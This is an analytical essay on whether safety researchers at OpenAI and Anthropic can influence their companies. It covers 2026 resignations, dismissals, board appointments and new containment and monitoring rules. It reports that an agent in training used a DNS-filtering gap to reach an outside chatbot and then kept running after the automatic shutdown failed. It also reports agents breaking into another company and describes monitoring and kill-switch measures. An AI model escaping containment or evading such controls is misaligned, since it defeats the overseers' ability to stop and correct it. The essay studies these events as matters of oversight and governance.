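OpenAI stopped much of the work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under its strictest security rules. Taken literally, a halt would have stopped all of the work, but OpenAI could answer that it had written stricter rules and allowed only the work that met them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

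The new rules concerned two areas in particular:

- **Isolation.** Models run code in more tightly sealed environments, and a break-in at one point should no longer be enough to reach the internet.
- **Monitoring.** Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough AI investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

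Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It also moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, so that research could restart sooner. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had struggled to get compute.

Leike had put security and monitoring on his list of neglected problems in May 2024, but the new system may not have been a response to him. OpenAI named the intrusion and Astra as its reasons, and the researchers who designed the system may never have thought about his posts.

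### Christiano's return

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment team until January 2021, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and became a member of the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can stop executives from releasing a model, while as a team leader he could only try to persuade them. He is the only member of the 2020–2021 group known to have returned in a position of authority.

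Christiano (2026) gave his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thought AI might soon do all the work of AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve themselves very quickly. Current training teaches agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead them to seek power and hide what they are doing. Recent incidents had persuaded him that this was more than a theoretical possibility. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective guesses.

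He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his appointment was not "an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they could check from outside. He was encouraged that the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders took the risk seriously.

Christiano mentioned neither group of leavers. OpenAI may have wanted his expertise, his reputation or both. A respected safety researcher on the board reassures the public whatever he achieves there, much as Open Philanthropy's grant may have done in 2017. Unlike Open Philanthropy, Christiano said publicly as he joined that the company was not doing enough.

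### The September pause

Altman told employees at a September meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down if rival companies did too. Siddiqui linked this caution to resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about agents. Departures therefore seem to have played some part, but the most famous one that month was Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) noted that the Hugging Face attack had contributed to that resignation.

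On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In another incident four days later, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The agent used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help while working on a research question.

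The new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It added two independent barriers to the network and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch.

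During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent, which also made unauthorised behaviour a bigger worry. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

Safety staff objected, and the company publicly held back a major product. No similar case is known from the months before either exit. The staff were in an unusually strong position because they could cite a recent escape, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day about the pressure on their industry. It is hard to know whether the same researchers would have prevailed without these events.

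OpenAI also published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*| that day.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Within days, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, who managed programmes for the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

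 OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust that their work required.

The three fired safety researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the letter's recipients as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. The Information had published an article on how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, and the researchers denied leaking worries about this to the publication. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to give outside auditors less access.

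Each had heard a different reason, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reported:

- **Korbak** was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies sharing any.
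- **Wang** says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its technicians never acted on her request to remove it.

OpenAI called the conduct of the three safety researchers it fired a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once. In a memo to staff, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations on monitoring, outside auditors and open discussion, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

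OpenAI has not published the evidence, so nobody outside the company can tell who is right. NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that contact with METR was at least part of the case. The dismissals could still have been proper, because someone whose job is to talk to auditors can tell them things he shouldn't. METR, which would know what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

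The dispute closely resembles Aschenbrenner's in 2024, including the alleged leak and the contested motive. This time the staff could write to a committee without Altman that had a former head of alignment as a member, but they did so only after they had lost their jobs.

### The November measures

On 18 November OpenAI brought its new rules together in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company said it had tightened its requirements for training, testing and release because of the Hugging Face intrusion. As 日本時事新聞 describes them, the rules divide a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before it moves to the next:

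| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, for ordinary work | Alignment, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI reasons that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm from a model in training, so it must contain the model. It trains its leading models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. Containment matters less once employees use a model for real work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI called this step a major change in risk, and it tests a model's alignment first.

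OpenAI responded to the failure of 20 September with a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The cutoff happens in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room itself breaks down, research on the leading models stops.

OpenAI also wants evidence of safety before it trains a model. In September it proposed "safety cases", structured arguments that a training run is acceptably safe, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. It admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous and called them an aspiration. By November it said it would stop training or withhold a model if the evidence was inadequate.

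Outsiders can check some of this more easily than the 2023 compute pledge, because 35 seconds is a definite number and OpenAI has promised independent testing of its most capable models before release. But OpenAI still judges whether the evidence is good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews some decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

Employees also gained a formal route for reporting incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, whether or not it did any harm. If colleagues disagree about publishing, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had called for an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI's own leaders and is not one of those bodies.

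## What do the two exits show about influence from within?

Dario Amodei and Jan Leike had more influence at OpenAI than almost anyone else there who worried about AI, and both decided it was not enough. There are at least four explanations, and they lead to different advice for someone thinking of joining an AI company:

- **Commercial pressure.** Safety staff lose whenever safety conflicts with revenue or speed. If so, they should win only when their work also helps the product, whoever is in charge.
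- **Collective leverage.** Safety staff have power only while many valuable employees could credibly leave together. Joint threats should then work and lone resignations should fail.
- **Particular leaders.** The obstacle was Altman and the people around him. Similar staff should then do much better under someone else.
- **Struggles for control.** The leavers mainly wanted authority. They should then have cared more about who was in charge than about any safety policy, and the exits would teach us little about safety influence.

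### Commercial pressure

Much of OpenAI's history fits this explanation. InstructGPT made the company's models easier to sell, and OpenAI released it to customers within about a year of Leike's arrival. The Superalignment team's research had no customers, and executives refused its requests for processors.

Other AI companies face the same pressure. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) argues that all the leading companies have to develop more powerful AI quickly, and that this will make them behave more alike. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Global News). He was also proud of his work there, and his remark is too general to tie to any decision.

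But this is not true in every case. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected, and it had already accepted expensive new monitoring.

Someone who blames commercial pressure could reply that OpenAI was still protecting its revenue, because recklessness had become expensive by then. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies would have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones.

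This explanation is partly right, but if every concession counts as disguised self-interest, no evidence could count against it. A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that safety staff usually lose disputes when caution costs money and nobody outside the company would notice its absence. The refusals of compute before May 2024 fit this pattern.

### Collective leverage

The obvious evidence that employees have leverage when they act together comes from November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and the directors gave way within days. The case of Amodei's group is harder to reconcile with this, because Altman would not meet Amodei's terms even though Amodei had rare skills and colleagues who were ready to leave with him.

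Perhaps Altman thought that accepting the terms would be worse than losing a dozen people, since he would have had to give up control of research and probably lose Brockman. The group may also have been unwilling to bargain by then, since its members were already planning a company, and managers have little reason to make concessions to people they expect to lose anyway.

Bad publicity and new evidence of danger can apparently have some of the same effect as a threatened walkout. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause within a week of Vox's report, though nobody had threatened to walk out. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra are not known to have threatened a walkout either.

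Paul Christiano used similar reasoning on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, when he said a pause in AI development would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). That is nearly true by definition, because "everyone" includes both chief executives. The harder case is when most of the researchers want a pause and the executives do not, and there is no known example of it.

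### Particular leaders

People in both groups distrusted Altman, and so did the directors who removed him. But Anthropic has had protest resignations too, which suggests that Altman was not most of the problem. One of those who resigned, Jacob Coxon, could compare the two companies because he had worked at both on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. According to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, he thinks neither acts responsibly enough. He says that many people at OpenAI have not taken in how large the danger is, and that people at Anthropic understand it much better but carry on because they have concluded that someone else will build the technology if they do not. Each company believes it cannot be the first to stop. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, so he knew OpenAI better.

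Altman was also chief executive throughout, both when OpenAI gave the Superalignment team too little compute and when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so his character alone can't explain why safety staff lost in the first case and won in the second.

The best reply is that the complaints about the two companies differ. Amodei, Sutskever and McCauley all accused Altman of dishonesty. Anthropic's former employees tend to say that honest people there have reasoned themselves into racing. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, one of them, Zarkesh (2026), is sure that Amodei is "driven by an immense care for the world" and notes that few people leave the company.

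Dishonesty by leaders especially damages influence from within, because staff cannot tell when they have won. A researcher who believes a false promise of compute will stop arguing for it. So who is in charge probably matters a good deal, even though changing the leader does not remove the competition.

### Struggles for control

This explanation fits 2020 best, since Amodei wanted to run OpenAI's research and be rid of Brockman. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib thought the 2024 resignations made it hard to believe that the board's fight with Altman six months earlier was ordinary corporate politics. He allowed that one could have seen it that way in November 2023.

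Salib reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher who feared AI, because it had the best models to study, a great deal of money, and a good position from which to raise the alarm. He thought people who were sincere about the danger would give this up only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. He rejected the alternative explanation that the Superalignment team had become obsolete and its heads were "trying desperately to stay relevant", because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

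The point about obsolescence is convincing, but the rest is less so because Leike gave up less than Salib supposed. He was soon doing alignment research at Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. Sutskever also said when he left that he trusted OpenAI to build safe AGI. Kokotajlo is a better example for Salib, since he is not known to have wanted anyone's job and was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth.

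Even a fight over control can tell us something about safety influence. Amodei had rank, compute and a sympathetic director. If he still thought he had to take charge of research to get the caution he wanted, then one of the people best placed to try persuasion had found it inadequate. A sceptic can answer that ambitious people usually conclude they need more power, which may also have been true of him.

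### Did the first exit weaken those who stayed?

Hirschman worried that an organisation loses its best critics first. Something like this happened at OpenAI, but mostly among its leaders. Although the alignment staff grew after the first exit, they had lost two allies among the executives and soon lost Karnofsky on the board too.

Anthropic also gave later dissenters somewhere to go. In principle this should have strengthened them, because a threat to leave is more believable when a rival is hiring. But it may also have weakened them, because researchers who can do the same work elsewhere have less reason to fight for it where they are, and executives who find them tiresome can let them go without feeling guilty. Leike and Schulman both moved to Anthropic, and neither is known to have used the possibility of moving there to bargain with OpenAI.

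### Why did the staff's threat work in 2023 when resignations did little in 2024?

The employees who wanted Altman back made their threat before leaving, so the directors could still prevent the walkout. They asked for something the board could do in a day. Microsoft was ready to hire them, and OpenAI could not have continued without them.

The 2024 group had almost none of this. Its members mostly made their objections public after resigning, when OpenAI could no longer keep them by making concessions. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people were working on AGI safety, which would have been about 4% of the staff at the time of the board crisis. They also had no common demand.

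The 2023 letter is poor evidence that safety staff could slow OpenAI down by organising as well as Altman's supporters did. Many of those supporters had shares to sell, and getting Altman back protected their value. Threatening to leave unless OpenAI slowed down would have gone against the same people's financial interests. Such a threat might still work if enough of them were frightened.

Outsiders can also learn from resignations. Thane Ruthenis, a commentator thezvi quotes, called the 2024 departures good news. He thought OpenAI's alignment researchers had already been powerless to change the company's direction, and that their leaving at least made this obvious to everyone else. Tristan Wegner, whom thezvi also quotes, feared the departures might lead companies to hire fewer people who openly worry about AI.

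### The case for staying

80,000 Hours' recommendation on working inside these companies is "it's complicated". Its case for joining is largely that safety researchers inside a leading company may have stronger models, more compute and better collaborators than they would elsewhere, and that people who write safety procedures can see the systems those procedures are for. It thinks such work can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It recommends some jobs in alignment, governance and information security, but advises people to avoid most others, including sales, communications and building larger models, unless they trust the company's leaders a great deal.

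OpenAI's history provides some evidence that safety staff can have influence from within. InstructGPT probably improved the truthfulness of models that millions of people later used, and developing it required GPT-3. Insiders also know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI's researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra while the public had no access to it, so outsiders could hardly have raised the same concern.

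80,000 Hours does not put much weight on changing a company's decisions. It writes that wanting to influence the culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job. It warns that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will in many cases make no difference and can backfire. It adds that criticism carries much more weight when it comes from a high performer. Amodei's career partly supports this. He got his way on the language project because OpenAI needed his team.

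In September 2026, Christiano made a more ambitious case for influence from within, and from a more powerful position. He wrote that he was joining OpenAI's board because the company could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He argued that the world would eventually need domestic and international coordination, but that until then AI developers could do a lot by themselves, such as slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about the risks and working towards common standards.

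Two months later he told Patel that developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now". He argued that if American companies made further advances and later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal the methods and race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the security problem would take months, possibly six to twelve. Constantin reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

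Leopold Aschenbrenner told OpenAI's board much the same about security in 2023, and says he got a warning for it. Christiano has now said it on a podcast while serving as a director. He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. When he joined the board, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4%. He is still worried and still speaks openly about the risks. It is not publicly known whether he has changed any of OpenAI's decisions.

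People also stay because they hope to be there when something goes badly wrong, but the results have been mixed. The clearest case of employees deciding the outcome of a crisis came in November 2023, when nearly all of them, presumably including most of the safety staff, signed a letter that helped defeat the directors who were trying to hold Altman to account. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra did better, in that it was delayed, but within days OpenAI dismissed three other safety staff, for reasons the two sides dispute.

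Anyone who stays for the sake of a future crisis must still be willing to act when it comes. 80,000 Hours warns about "golden handcuffs", or pay that is hard to give up, and about colleagues whom the company has selected for their belief in its decisions. It advises people to keep friends, savings and sources of opinion outside the company. This advice is sensible but may be hard to follow for years in a job that takes up most of one's time.

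### The cost of lending credibility and talent

Safety staff also benefit their company, partly by improving its reputation. The Superalignment team had famous leaders and a public promise of compute, which made OpenAI look careful whether or not the promise meant much. Ruthenis thought this was the purpose. He was guessing at OpenAI's motives, but the team would have improved the company's reputation regardless.

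The company also benefits from its safety staff's skills. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, has arguably sped up the whole field. It guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but notes that people disagree strongly about which research does.

80,000 Hours is unconvinced by people who answer that the company would have hired someone else anyway. A company that offers you a job probably thinks you will do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, you will probably do more harm than they would.

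*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against joining any of the leading AI companies. According to the post, none of them has described a workable way to align AI smarter than humans, and one more researcher, even one who can resist the incentives, is unlikely to improve the odds much. If the company discovers something important about alignment, its contracts may stop the researcher from taking the discovery elsewhere.

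OpenAI's record is better than this last point suggests, because its researchers published the InstructGPT method and the work on weak-to-strong generalisation, so other companies could use both. Contracts and internal rules restricted what people said about the company and the risks of AGI more than they restricted the publication of technical methods, and Kokotajlo and Brundage complained about those limits on what they could say.

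The objection about the marginal researcher is stronger, but it doesn't fully support the post's conclusion, because it applies equally to one more researcher at a university or a nonprofit. The relevant comparison is between what the same person could do inside an AI company and outside one. Outside options have improved a great deal since 2020, and 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, think tanks and nonprofits such as METR among them.

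80,000 Hours also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses in a note. Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. The guide criticises these companies enough that the conflict does not discredit it, but few people in the debate are far removed from the companies they are judging.

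### What did leaving achieve?

In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules requiring precautions that depend on how dangerous its models become. According to 80,000 Hours, this seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies over the following year. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, helped bring about the pause of August 2026.

If 80,000 Hours is right, Amodei's group may have constrained OpenAI more by founding a competitor than it had by arguing with Altman. The connection is only probable, because OpenAI had its own reasons to write such a policy and the evidence is mostly the order of events.

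Leaving also created another leading AI company. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, writes that the split led to a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. But the people who left may have done more to start the race while they were still at OpenAI. Karen Hao reports in her book that GPT-3, which they had built, convinced DeepMind to put more resources into large language models. Google's leaders reacted more slowly and panicked only over ChatGPT, which came out after the group had left.

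### Zarkesh's letter and the "race to the top"

Shaya Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has made the AI race worse. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He resigned partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. About three months later, on 26 November 2026, he published a letter to his former colleagues.

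Zarkesh's argument begins with a belief he once shared. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromising on safety to stay ahead becomes easier to justify. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the front without speeding up progress, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

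All of this depends on distrusting the other companies. Zarkesh therefore worries that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, especially of Altman, because its staff would find it harder to justify their own speed if they thought better of OpenAI. He believes this has held back cooperation between the companies and with China. If he is right, the distrust that Amodei now gives as his main reason for leaving OpenAI has become a reason for Anthropic to build faster.

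He also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent decision to delay training its next leading model. He praises OpenAI for publishing its perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well its models predict text. He calls this "a true olive branch", though he concedes that OpenAI may expect to benefit commercially from a slowdown tied to that measure.

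Amodei's usual defence is a "race to the top", in which safety advances by a leading company eventually spread to the others. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports Zarkesh's answer that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence. Zarkesh complained that Amodei had covered OpenAI's disclosure in a single sentence of an essay, and he wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

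The scaling policies count in Amodei's favour. OpenAI adopted its own version less than three years after a bitter split, so a company can evidently copy a rival it dislikes. Anthropic's distrust also has grounds unrelated to its business. OpenAI's own directors removed Altman because they could not rely on what he told them. Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical reasons, and it may be justified even if it is convenient for Anthropic.

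But besides imitation, a slowdown requires each company to believe that the others will keep to the spirit of an agreement, because outside inspectors will always leave some things to judgement. The argument in Zarkesh's letter is strongest on this point. Some of the people at OpenAI have also changed since 2020. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, has called racing towards self-improving AI risky. He favours voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules, according to Fortune.

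In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between Amodei's and Zarkesh's. He thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". In his view, Anthropic might succeed if AI safety mostly requires competence and people who care, but the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder. So how much the 2020–2021 group achieved by leaving depends partly on how difficult alignment turns out to be, which nobody knows yet.

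### How far can two cases take us?

The two exits are not independent. Amodei's group founded Anthropic, which Leike and Schulman later joined, and Sutskever was involved in both sets of quarrels. If the two groups had similar complaints, that is partly because the earlier events led to the later ones.

Both exits also happened at one company under one chief executive, which makes it hard to separate the effects of Altman's character from those of OpenAI's unusual structure, its dependence on Microsoft or competitive pressure. Anthropic's recent resignations offer a limited comparison, because its founders brought habits and resentments from OpenAI. Google DeepMind would be a better comparison, because it faces similar competition and has safety researchers but has had no joint departure as well known as these.

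Studying resignations also biases the findings toward failure, because people resign in protest when they think influence has failed. A researcher who persuades a manager to fix something before a launch rarely announces it, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid doing so. Most of Christiano's old team stayed after he left, and they may have thought their influence was worth having. This approach may also miss some failures, among people who gave up objecting and kept their jobs.

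Nearly all the witnesses have interests at stake, including Zarkesh, who has his own resignation to justify. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up a great deal to speak freely makes his account of his motives more believable, but it does not make him better informed about what the executives were doing. OpenAI has not published its records of compute requests and release decisions, which would answer more questions than further interviews.
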